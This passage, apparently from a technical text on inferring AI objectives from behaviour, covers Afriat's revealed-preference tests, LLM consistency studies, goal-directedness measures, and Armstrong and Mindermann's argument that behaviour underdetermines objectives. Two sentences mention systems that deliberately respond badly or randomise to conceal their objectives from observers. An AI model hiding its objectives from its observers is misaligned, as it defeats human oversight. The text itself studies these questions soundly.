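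A single-letter answer is also a narrow sample of a model's behaviour. When Buchanan and Foster let four of the models reason in writing before answering, Llama's estimate fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 and Ministral's from 0.0114 to 0.0065, while the other two models' estimates rose. To predict what a model will do with somebody's savings, an observer should therefore measure its choices under the same instructions, and with the same amount of reasoning, as when it is used.

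## Testing whether any single objective explains the choices

Every method in the previous section produces an objective, whether or not the system has one. Buchanan and Foster's regression would give a figure for a model's aversion to risk even if its answers followed no utility function. The observer should therefore also check whether any utility function could explain the choices. If the system is dividing a limited budget, economists can test this without a noise model or a list of candidate objectives.

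Suppose the claims checker has ten hours of investigators' time a day to divide between theft claims and water damage claims. On Monday, a theft check takes one hour and a water damage check takes two. On Tuesday, a different team takes two hours for a theft check and one for a water damage check. The hours per check are the prices, and the ten hours are the budget.

### Afriat's theorem

If a system buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, its objective must rank the first at least as high. If the other bundle would have cost less, the objective must rank the first strictly higher, because the system could have bought the other and had something left to spend. Economists call this revealed preference.

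On Monday, a theft check takes 1 hour and a water damage check takes 2. The program makes 2 theft checks and 4 water damage checks, which takes 10 hours. On Tuesday, the times per check are swapped, and the program makes 4 theft checks and 2 water damage checks, which again takes 10 hours. Tuesday's combination would have taken only 8 hours on Monday, so Monday's choice implies a higher ranking for Monday's combination. Monday's combination would also have taken only 8 hours on Tuesday, so Tuesday's choice implies the opposite ranking. No utility function that increases with extra checks can produce both rankings.

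Contradictions can also run through longer chains, in which the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids all of them. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that it is the only condition a finite set of purchases has to meet. For purchases x₁, …, x_N at prices p₁, …, p_N, three statements are equivalent:

- Some utility function that rises with the quantity of every good makes each purchase the best that the system could afford.
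- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers u₁, …, u_N and positive numbers λ₁, …, λ_N such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t · [p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t]

Here p_t·x_s is the cost of bundle s at the prices of time t, u_t is the utility of purchase t, and λ_t is the value of an extra unit of budget at that time. The inequality means that bundle s can't be better than bundle t by more than the extra spending would have been worth. For Monday and Tuesday, both cost differences are 8 − 10 = −2, so

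u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂

Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

If the program had instead chosen (4, 3) on Monday and (3, 4) on Tuesday, each bundle would have taken 11 hours on the other day, and there would be no contradiction. The observer could then build a utility function from any solution of the inequalities:

U(x) = the smallest value, over all t, of u_t + λ_t · [p_t·x − p_t·x_t]

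Many objectives U fit the same choices, so the data give a range of predictions. Suppose each check of either kind took one hour on Wednesday and the program had eight hours. The choices from the first two days would rule out six or more checks of either kind, but they would not determine whether the program makes three, four or five theft checks. The data also give only the order of the program's preferences, because any increasing transformation of U fits equally well. The observer therefore can't measure how strong those preferences are, as they could with log-odds.

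The test is informative only if we assume that more is better. Without that assumption, a utility function that scores every bundle equally would explain any purchases, just as a reward of zero makes every policy optimal in inverse reinforcement learning. Even with it, the test is uninformative when there is only one good, because a system that prefers more will spend its whole budget on that good.

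### The critical cost efficiency index

A single inconsistent choice can make the system fail the test. To measure how badly it fails, Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index in 1973. The observer counts one bundle as preferred to another only if the other would have used no more than a share e of what the system spent. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. On both Monday and Tuesday, the alternative would have used 8 of the 10 hours, so the contradiction holds for any e above 0.8 and disappears at 0.8, which is therefore the index. A common reading is that the program behaves as if it wasted up to 20% of its budget.

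If the system spent money instead of hours, a trader could exploit the contradiction by buying each bundle for 8 on the day it is cheaper and selling it to the system for 10 on the other day. The trader would make a profit of 4 for every 20 the system spends.

The index depends only on the worst contradiction, not on how common contradictions are. If only two of a program's 25 purchases clash, by as much as Monday's and Tuesday's do, its index is still 0.8. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes several alternatives. One, the Houtman-Maks index, is the largest share of the purchases that are consistent with one another, which here is 24 out of 25, or 0.96. It suits a system that has one objective and occasionally makes a bad mistake, but it is hard to compute for large datasets.

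The efficiency index can also equal 1 when the purchases break the axiom, if the contradiction depends on two bundles costing exactly the same. Andrews (*Revealed Rationality*, 2026) proves that an observer can avoid this by drawing the prices at random from a continuous range, which gives exact ties zero probability. The proof assumes that the system spends its whole budget and responds only to the current prices and budget.

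### Tests that a random chooser would pass

Passing this test means little if a system that chooses at random would usually pass too. Suppose a program spends all ten hours each day but picks a random point on the budget line, with fractions of a check allowed. Its choices contradict each other only if it makes fewer than 3⅓ of a possible ten theft checks on Monday and fewer than 3⅓ of a possible ten water damage checks on Tuesday. Each has a probability of one third, so both happen one time in nine, and the program passes the other 89% of the time. Its average efficiency index is about 0.98.

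More choices make the test much harder to pass by luck. With ten days at Monday's prices and ten at Tuesday's, the random program passes with probability

1 − [1 − (2/3)¹⁰]² ≈ 3.4%

The budgets must also cross, so that each allows something the other doesn't. If the two options still take 1 and 2 hours per unit while the budget rises from 10 hours to 20, no pair of choices can be contradictory, because a program with 10 hours can't choose anything that takes 20.

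The relative durations of the two checks also matter. If one check takes five times as long as the other, instead of twice as long, and the times swap on the second day, a random program's choices contradict each other in only 2.8% of such pairs of days. If it takes 1.1 times as long, the figure rises to 23%, but then even the worst contradiction would save only about 9% of the budget, which is easy to miss if the observer's measurements are imprecise.

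### Purchases measured with noise

*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) considers a drone that tests whether an enemy radar is "cognitive", meaning that it adapts its signals to maximise some utility function. By flying more erratically in some directions than in others, the drone changes how much effort the radar needs to track it in each. These effort levels are the prices, and the radar's precision in each direction is the quantity bought. The drone can measure that precision only with some error, so an apparent contradiction might come from the radar's choices or from the measurement.

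Krishnamurthy gives a test for this case. Let x̄_t be the measured response and ε_t the measurement error.

1. Add the same slack T to the cost difference in every one of Afriat's inequalities, so that u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t · [p_t·x̄_s − p_t·x̄_t + T]. Find the smallest T, not below zero, for which they have a solution. Call it T*.
2. Simulate the measurement errors many times. For each simulation, compute M, the largest value of p_t·(ε_t − ε_s) over all pairs of responses. This is the most by which the errors could make a consistent pair look inconsistent.
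3. Reject the hypothesis that the radar maximises a utility function if M is as large as T* in fewer than, say, 5% of the simulations.

The method works because a slack of M always makes the inequalities solvable if the radar's true responses are consistent. So if noise could almost never account for T*, that is evidence against a utility function.

For the claims checker's Monday and Tuesday choices, T* is 2. Suppose the observer measured all four quantities with independent, normally distributed errors. With a standard deviation of 0.5, M would reach 2 about 21% of the time, so the observer could not reject the hypothesis. With a standard deviation of 0.2, M would reach 2 only about 0.16% of the time, so the observer could conclude that the choices really were inconsistent.

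The test can reject a real utility maximiser (a Type I error) or accept a system that isn't one (a Type II error). The 5% threshold limits the probability of a Type I error to 5%, provided the observer knows how the measurement errors are distributed. It doesn't limit the probability of a Type II error, because noise can also hide contradictions. For example, errors of half a check in each figure could turn (2, 4) and (4, 2) into (1.5, 3.5) and (4.5, 2.5), which are consistent. Krishnamurthy also states the converse of the argument above, that the true responses must be consistent whenever T* is no larger than M. This example contradicts that claim, since T* is 0 and M is 3.

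The observer can choose prices that reduce Type II errors, in which the test accepts responses that break the axiom. Krishnamurthy starts with arbitrary prices and estimates the error rate over repeated trials. The algorithm moves every price slightly up or down at random, tries the opposite move, and shifts the prices in the direction that produced fewer errors. Each step needs only two estimates, however many prices there are. The procedure may settle on prices that are better than similar ones but not the best overall.

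Failing the test doesn't prove that a system has no objective. The test allows for random errors in the observer's measurements, but not for random errors in the system's choices. A program with a utility function and Boltzmann errors will sometimes buy inconsistent bundles, and precise measurements will make the inconsistency clearer. A radar with information about the drone's probing might also respond badly on purpose, a possibility that Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

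### Consistency tests on language models

Language models suit these tests because they can answer any number of budget questions. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in 2023 on choices about risk, time, sharing money with others, and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Andrews also notes that the tests involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, and that richer tests would be more demanding.

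Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran similar tests on four later models. In each simulation, a model divided 100 points 25 times, at changing exchange rates. In the risk task, it divided them between two accounts, one of which, chosen at random, would pay out. In the sharing task, it divided them between itself and a stranger. Each model completed 100 simulations of each task. The human figures are ranges of averages from earlier experiments.

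| | Risk | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Humans | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

Wang and colleagues also simulated 100 agents that divided their points at random. These agents scored significantly lower than every model in both tasks, so an easy test doesn't fully explain the models' scores. But the two smaller models became less consistent when all 25 questions came in a single prompt, or when they had to pick from a list of options, so their scores partly reflect the question format.

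A program can score perfectly without weighing any risks. One that always spends half its budget on each of two goods scores exactly 1 at any prices, because those purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. The product is a very good predictive objective, but nothing in the program represents it, and the code could consist of a single division by two.

Researchers disagree about whether personas affect consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 finding by Wen that telling a model to act as, for example, a biotechnology expert or an economist makes it considerably less consistent. Wang and colleagues assigned their models various genders, ages, ethnicities, education levels and occupations, and found no significant effect on the index for any model. The results may differ because of the models, the tasks or the wording of the persona prompts.

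In separate games about sharing and risk, however, Wang and colleagues found that personas significantly changed what the models chose. So a model can be consistent within each persona but have different preferences across personas. Suppose it chooses (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) when told to act as an economist, and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) when told to act as a nurse. The choices are consistent within each persona, but combined they have an index of 0.8. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions. That is sensible for testing one role, but an observer testing whether the model has a single objective should also combine the batches.

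Answers to different wordings of the same question belong in a single batch, and Andrews would count any contradiction between them against the model. A model like Llama 3.1 8B, whose estimated risk aversion depended on the prompt's layout, might pass the test under each layout separately but fail when the observer pools the answers.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the version of the model and the subject of the choices. He recommends them as diagnostics of a trained system, but not as evidence that it has a stable utility function of the kind economists use to measure welfare. Andrews is more optimistic, because a model that satisfies the axiom has passed every possible test of utility maximisation on the same data. But he too stresses that consistency does not restrict what the objective is,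 so a model could pass while maximising something terrible.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Most systems don't divide budgets, so observers need a more general way to measure how far an objective explains behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision among n actions, the score is

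score = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

where π_β is the policy that makes Boltzmann choices with the utility function in question, and E is an average over the situations the system meets and the actions it actually takes. For a series of decisions, the terms add up. MacDermott and colleagues use Boltzmann choice because, as in the maximum-entropy method, it is the most random policy that fits a given average. Choosing the β that predicts best allows for systems of any competence, and also means that the score stays the same if every utility doubles.

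Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. The utility function gives 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β satisfies

exp(β) / [exp(β) + exp(−β)] = 0.8

so β = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this policy is 0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin flip it is log ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. Similar calculations give the other scores:

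| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The scores are in nats per decision, like the evidence for the size-sensitive objective in the previous section. A typical log of 24 runs from the 80% mouse is about 100 times as probable if the mouse is seeking cheese with this β as it is if the mouse is flipping a coin.

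A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it, because a negative β predicts its moves perfectly. This makes sense if the question is whether the behaviour could be an accident, since always missing the cheese is as unlikely by chance as always finding it. But it would mislead anyone who took a high score to mean that the mouse likes cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple remedy, making the score negative when a system does worse than random choice.

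When the utility function is unknown, the observer can take the highest score over a whole class of them. The class must not be too broad, because any system that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score if the utility function can reward it for exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. An observer of the claims checker should look at the effects of its decisions, such as the length of the queue or the amount of fraud paid, rather than the decisions themselves. If the observer leaves out the effect that the program is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

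The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target on a grid of 40 squares from one square to four. The best policy's score on the target's own reward function fell as the target grew, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When the observer could consider other reward functions, the score stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest part of the target and so seemed to be pursuing a smaller one. An observer who relied on the highest score would have inferred an objective narrower than the real one.

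Computing the score also requires knowing what would have happened under other policies, which a log doesn't record. The observer can find this out by running those policies or by using a model of the environment. This is simple for a mouse on a grid, but for an insurer it would require a model of how customers and investigators respond.

### Two other measures of goal-directedness

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, rather than a device, which just maps inputs to outputs. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the method considers many possible utility functions, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and assumes that an agent makes epsilon-greedy errors. The preference for simplicity is another way to avoid crediting every system with an objective. A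 utility function that rewards exactly what the system did at each step fits perfectly, but it is so complicated that it has a very low prior probability.

The result is the observer's confidence that the system is an agent, whereas maximum entropy goal-directedness measures how much an objective helps predict the system's choices. The noise models also differ. Boltzmann choice, unlike epsilon-greedy choice, can explain why a mouse makes more mistakes when the cheese is small.

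Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds. Their own measure compares two ways of generating a policy: picking one at random, or picking a reward function at random and then finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score is

G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy)

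The mouse has four fixed policies: go towards the cheese, go away from it, always go left and always go right. Each has a probability of ¼ if chosen at random. If the reward depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, a random reward function makes going towards it optimal half the time and going away from it optimal the other half. Those two policies each score ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, and the other two score 0. As with the previous measure, avoiding the cheese scores as high as seeking it.

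Larger environments have too many policies to list, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate which method produced a given policy. If the two methods are equally common in the training data and the classifier gives a 90% probability that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's score is 0.9/0.1 = 9. They tried this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each, where half the policies were optimal for some reward function and half were random. The most useful clue was whether the policy had any state it would stay in forever, which was less common among the optimal policies.

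They also compared ordinary random reward functions with sparse ones, which require more planning because they give a reward in only a few states. As a loose analogy for language models, they trained copies of Llama 2 7B on maths problems with feedback on either every token or one random token per answer. A classifier trained to tell these copies apart by their internal activity also worked on models trained on another set of maths problems. It placed models trained with feedback on ten tokens between the other two. However, the classifier may detect only the type of training, and feedback on a single token doesn't obviously require a model to plan ahead, so this result is weak evidence about goal-directedness.

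### Random choices that serve an objective

All three measures have trouble with mixed strategies. Suppose the claims checker's job is to deter fraud, and a cheat gains 50 if nobody checks his claim and loses 50 if an investigator catches him. The equilibrium is to check half of all claims at random. A program that checks claims this way does its job perfectly, but its maximum entropy goal-directedness is 0 for every utility function, as it is for a broken program that flips a coin.

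The original claims checker, which checks 30% of claims, does no better. In the equilibrium of the inspection game, the insurer is indifferent between checking a claim and passing it, so Boltzmann choice predicts a 50% check rate for any β. The program therefore scores 0 on the insurer's real utility function. It scores 0.08 on a utility function that counts only the cost of investigators, because that function correctly predicts that the program will pass most claims. An observer who trusted the higher score would conclude that the program was trying to avoid checks, though not very reliably.

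The measure fails here because it compares the two actions claim by claim, while cheaters respond to the overall rate of checking. The other two methods don't help either. An epsilon-greedy noise model treats the rarer action as an error. Xu and Rivera look for policies that are nearly optimal in an environment that doesn't adapt, where choosing at random has no advantage.

The observer could instead treat the check rate for a whole month as one decision, with eleven options from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. If 30% deters fraud most cheaply, a program that always picks it gets the maximum score, log 11, or about 2.40. But a program that someone set to 30% for no reason gets the same score. To tell them apart, the observer would need to see whether the program's rate changed in months when the best rate was different, for example after courts had raised the penalty for fraud.

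## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Every method so far has relied on an assumption about how a system gets from its objective to its actions. Afriat's test assumes that the system always buys the best bundle it can afford, and the maximum-entropy method assumes Boltzmann errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude that without any such assumption, behaviour reveals nothing about the objective, even to an observer who knows what the system would do in every possible situation. They were writing about an AI system that tries to learn what a person wants, but the argument applies to any observer and any system.

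### Every objective fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word planner for whatever turns an objective into a policy. It includes the system's skill, but also its ignorance, biases and noise. Boltzmann choice with a given β is one planner, and a perfect maximiser is another. If R is the objective (here a reward function) and p is the planner, the policy is

π = p(R)

The observer sees only the behaviour π and has to work out both the planner p and the objective R. The first theorem is that any R is compatible with π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the objective it receives and always returns π, so p(R) = π for every R. For example, the claims checker's objective might be to reduce the insurer's carbon emissions, while its planner turns every objective into checking 30% of claims.

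Nobody would believe that explanation, but the observer can't refute it from any log, so they need some other reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is never imply what ought to be without a further premise.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the system achieve its objective. Suppose the insurer wants to replace the claims checker with a better program that has the same objective, which scores one action 1 and the other −1. A replacement that always passes claims loses 2 per claim if checking is the action that scores 1. One that tosses a fair coin loses 1 per claim on average whichever action scores 1, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. For any policy the helper follows, there is an objective under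 which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any objective.

If a system acts optimally, an observer can remove most ambiguities about its objective by watching it in enough different environments. The objective's scale remains ambiguous, but this is harmless because scale doesn't change the ranking of policies. If the system may be making mistakes, however, more data doesn't help. The observer must then also infer the system's planner, the process that turns its objective into actions, and a planner that ignores the objective can fit the behaviour in any new environment too.

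### Three degenerate pairs and a reversed one

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs of planner and objective that fit any policy but are useless as explanations. Their proof uses policies that follow a fixed rule, so suppose that the claims checker takes its random numbers from a generator with a known seed. The three degenerate pairs are then:

- The objective is zero for everything, and the planner simply follows the rule. The program wants nothing and checks the claims it checks.
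- The objective gives 1 for whatever decision the rule makes and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The program wants to make exactly the decisions it makes, and always succeeds.
- The objective gives −1 for whatever decision the rule makes and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The program wants to avoid every decision it makes, and always fails.

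A fourth construction takes any explanation that fits, including a sensible one, and reverses both p and R. If p is a perfect maximiser, its reverse is a perfect minimiser, and a perfect minimiser of −R does the same thing as a perfect maximiser of R. Suppose the sensible explanation is that the claims checker's objective is to catch fraud and it is fairly good at doing so. The reversed explanation is that its objective is for fraud to succeed and it is fairly good at preventing that. Both explanations predict the same decision for every claim.

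### Why preferring the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists routinely face several theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, which is the measure that mathematicians use to define randomness. They then argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits yields the policy when the planner is applied to the objective. This takes very little extra code, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
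2. A little more code turns the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair of all.
4. Reversing a pair also takes very little code, and reversing it again restores the original. A pair and its reverse therefore have almost the same complexity.

How much code a step takes depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the character 0 stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes a million characters. Switching from one language to another changes all complexities by at most a fixed amount, but for some pairs of languages that amount is enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps above are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Still, the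 steps only involve operations such as finding the largest value in a list or putting a minus sign in front of a number, which take a line or two in any ordinary language.

A small difference in complexity can still matter, because the usual way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve the probability for each extra bit. If minimising took ten bits more than maximising, the sensible explanation would be about 1,000 times as probable as its reverse. But in a language with a built-in command for minimising and none for maximising, the reversed explanation could be more probable. The observer's conclusion about whether the system is trying to catch fraud or help it would then depend on which commands the language's designer chose to include.

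Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They call this a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong this bias is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and why it is a bias at all. The policy contains none of these judgements, and people disagree about them.

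However, a very complex explanation can still be the shortest way to generate a very complex policy. If a system does contain an objective and a separate planner, describing those two parts may take less code than any alternative. The same worry would apply to physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Physicists don't take such laws seriously, and their preference for simplicity has served them well. This objection gives some reason to think that simplicity can rule out the degenerate pairs, but not the reversed one, which is nearly as simple as the original.

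Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its objective, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the objective's complexity still allows the pair whose objective is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the other two degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the objective to be about equally complex still allows an explanation that uses one degenerate pair for half of all situations and another for the rest.

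### The claims checker with an unknown amount of noise

The claims checker may be choosing its mix of checks and passes deliberately. Or its policy may be to pass every claim, while a fault replaces 60% of its decisions with a fair coin toss. It would then pass 40% + 30% = 70% of claims and check the other 30%.

A result from 2026 covers this case exactly. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study how to learn from an expert whose actions are sometimes corrupted. They write the observed policy as

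observed = (1 − η) · clean + η · noise

where η is the corruption rate. If both η and the noise are known, the clean policy follows by simple arithmetic. If neither is known, the observer may be unable to identify it. Suppose the clean policy always takes action a, and the corruption rate is α. Then for any lower rate η, the clean policy

[(1 − α) / (1 − η)] · (always a) + [(α − η) / (1 − η)] · noise

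produces exactly the same behaviour. With "always pass" as the action, a fair coin as the noise and α = 60%, these are some of the possibilities:

| Corruption rate | Clean policy's check rate | Observed check rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 25% | 30% |
| 40% | 16.7% | 30% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% |

With a log of a billion claims, an engineer could measure the last column very precisely but would learn nothing about the other two. If the noise doesn't have to be a fair coin, even "always check" is possible, with a fault that makes the program pass 70% of claims. Repairing the fault could therefore leave the engineer with a program that checks all claims, none, or some of them.

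Sriraman and colleagues show that three assumptions are enough to identify the clean policy. The clean policy must never randomise, the noise must give no single action a probability above some limit ρ, and the corruption rate must be at most some α for which α(1 + ρ) < 1. The clean policy's action then appears at least 1 − α of the time and any other action at most αρ of the time, so the most common action is the clean one. If the noise is a fair coin, ρ is 0.5, and an α of 60% meets the condition because 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, which is below 1. The observer would conclude that the claims checker's clean policy is to pass everything.

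For the claims checker, though, the first assumption decides the question in advance by excluding a deliberate mixture. The assumption is much more reasonable for the cases Sriraman and colleagues have in mind, such as a language model learning to solve maths problems from an imperfect teacher, because these problems usually have a correct answer. In one of their experiments, the teacher model sampled its words so randomly that it solved none of the test problems, but one of their methods still trained a student that could solve some. The experimenters had decided beforehand that the teacher's extra randomness was noise, and the student could not have learned this from the teacher's answers alone.

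They also find that how the learner gets its data matters. In the worst case, with a known corruption rate of 20% and a task of 50 steps, learning from a fixed log can take roughly 100,000 times as much data as learning from a clean expert. A learner needs far less data if it can ask what the expert would do in the situations the learner reaches. But asking more questions doesn't distinguish between the rows of the table, because the answers are the same for every row.

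### Assuming that the system is competent

The obvious reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that a system usually does things that serve its objective. This assumption rules out the reversed explanation, in which the system always picks the worst way to achieve its objective, and the planner that ignores its objective. They describe as promising some work that starts from a planner close to Boltzmann choice and adjusts it to fit a system with systematic biases.

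This reply leaves the theorem intact and adds the premise that the system is competent. Observers can't verify that premise from behaviour, because whether a system is competent depends on its objective. The premise also doesn't rule out the second degenerate pair, in which a perfectly competent program has the objective of making exactly the decisions it makes. To reject that pair, the observer also has to assume something about the objective, for example that it depends on results, such as the amount of fraud paid, rather than on the decisions themselves.

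Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Inferring an objective is therefore still possible despite the theorem, but the observer should state which assumptions the result depends on.

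### Changing what the system knows or can do

Another reply is to watch how behaviour changes when the system gets better information or fewer handicaps. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These opposite objectives lead to the same call.

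If Alice could see Bob's cards, the two objectives would lead to different actions. She would call with the better hand and fold with the worse one if she wanted money, and do the opposite if she wanted to flatter him. Similarly, the insurer could tell the claims checker which claims are false and see whether it starts to check those.

Testing a system by changing its information assumes that its objective stays the same and that it uses the information to pursue that objective. The theorem still applies, because the policy already includes what Alice would do if she could see Bob's cards. An Alice who wants to lose money but always picks the wrong way to do it would also call with the better hand and fold with the worse one. But once the observer assumes some competence, these tests can rule out many objectives that observing a single situation can't.

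Changing the system can also help an observer separate noise from policy. Suppose a repair to the claims checker's hardware is known to reduce the corruption rate from 60% to 20%. If the clean policy was to pass everything, the check rate should fall from 30% to 10%. If the mixture was the program's own policy and the hardware had never affected its decisions, the rate should stay at 30%. The observer has to assume that the repair changed only the noise, not the objective.

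### Finding out how the system was built

The theorem covers only inference from behaviour, so evidence of how the system was built can still narrow the choice. The insurer may have kept the instructions it gave the programmers, or the reward function it used in training. These records are good evidence of the intended or specified objective, but an observer who uses them to infer the finished program's objective has to assume that the programmers or the training succeeded.

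The code is better evidence than behaviour, if the observer can read it. Armstrong and Mindermann give two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. A reader of the first would conclude that Alice wants money, and a reader of the second that she wants Bob to win. But this works only if the variable labelled as the probability of winning actually represents that probability, and nothing in a brain or a neural network is labelled.

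Even complete knowledge of the mechanism may therefore not reveal the objective. In a discussion with Armstrong on the AI Alignment Forum, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of a human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Such a function would need its own assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake. Those assumptions are rarely controversial for a program of a few lines, so an observer who can read the claims checker's code and inspect its hardware should do that before worrying about the theorem.

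### Dennett's real patterns

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that a system has a true objective that its behaviour conceals. Daniel Dennett doubted that there always is one. His intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. The predictions can be very useful without being exact. In chess, he estimated, the strategy usually eliminates about 90% of an opponent's legal moves. On his view, if the strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system has the attributed beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

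In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers the objection that the beliefs and desires are then only in the observer's head. He uses six pictures of 900 dots each. The same program printed all six, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars, but it added different amounts of random noise. The bars are obvious in some pictures, and in one the noise has erased them. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the picture that is shorter than a list of all 900 dots, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. If noise has reversed a quarter of the dots, an efficient code needs about 730 bits to list the exceptions, plus a few to describe the bars. The pattern is real because this total is less than the 900 bits needed to list every dot. If noise has reversed half the dots, there is no pattern, because the exceptions alone take 900 bits.

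Dennett calls his position mild realism. He holds that the pattern is really in the data, but observers choose which pattern to use and how much noise to tolerate. A description such as "bars with 25% noise" is enough for some purposes, but others require the exact dots. He argues that two observers can therefore divide the same behaviour into pattern and noise differently, and both predict it well.

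To see how, take a version of the claims checker that receives equal numbers of four kinds of claim and checks them at these rates:

| | No receipt | Receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Large claim | 80% | 50% |
| Small claim | 50% | 20% |

One observer thinks the program targets large claims and that the exceptions are noise. Another thinks it targets claims without receipts. They make opposite predictions for half of all claims, but each is right 65% of the time. If each bet £1 at even odds on each of 1,000 claims, both would expect to make £300.

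Someone who recorded both details would give better probabilities than either observer here. Dennett makes a more radical claim, that two ways of ascribing beliefs to a person could differ substantially, even in some of their predictions, without any deeper fact that makes one of them correct. The choice between them would then depend on what the observer wants to do and how much added complexity is worth accepting for a given gain in accuracy.

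### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and argue that any measure of goal-directedness reveals only how well a model fits a system. In some of their examples, such as a mouse searching a grid that contains no cheese or one where every route ends in the same black hole, random wandering is as good as any other strategy. These examples do little to weaken MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which gives a score of zero when a system can't affect the utility in question. Zero seems the right score when behaviour contains no evidence either way, and Rajcic and Søgaard think such problems would be easy to fix.

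A more serious objection concerns the level of detail at which a goal is described. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food, or it may want to stop another mouse from getting the cheese. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for bread, but there is always a more specific goal that no experiment has yet distinguished from the others. The observer therefore has to decide which differences are worth considering before measuring anything.

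They also point out that most measures assume a single agent whose surroundings don't react to it. When two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To do so, the second mouse must consider what the first believes about it, and this calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of options grows. A system may likewise randomise its choices to conceal its objective from observers.

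Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put systems in realistic simulations and observe how persistent their behaviour is under different conditions, without assuming that an internal goal causes it. They don't object to using the existing measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state the assumptions.

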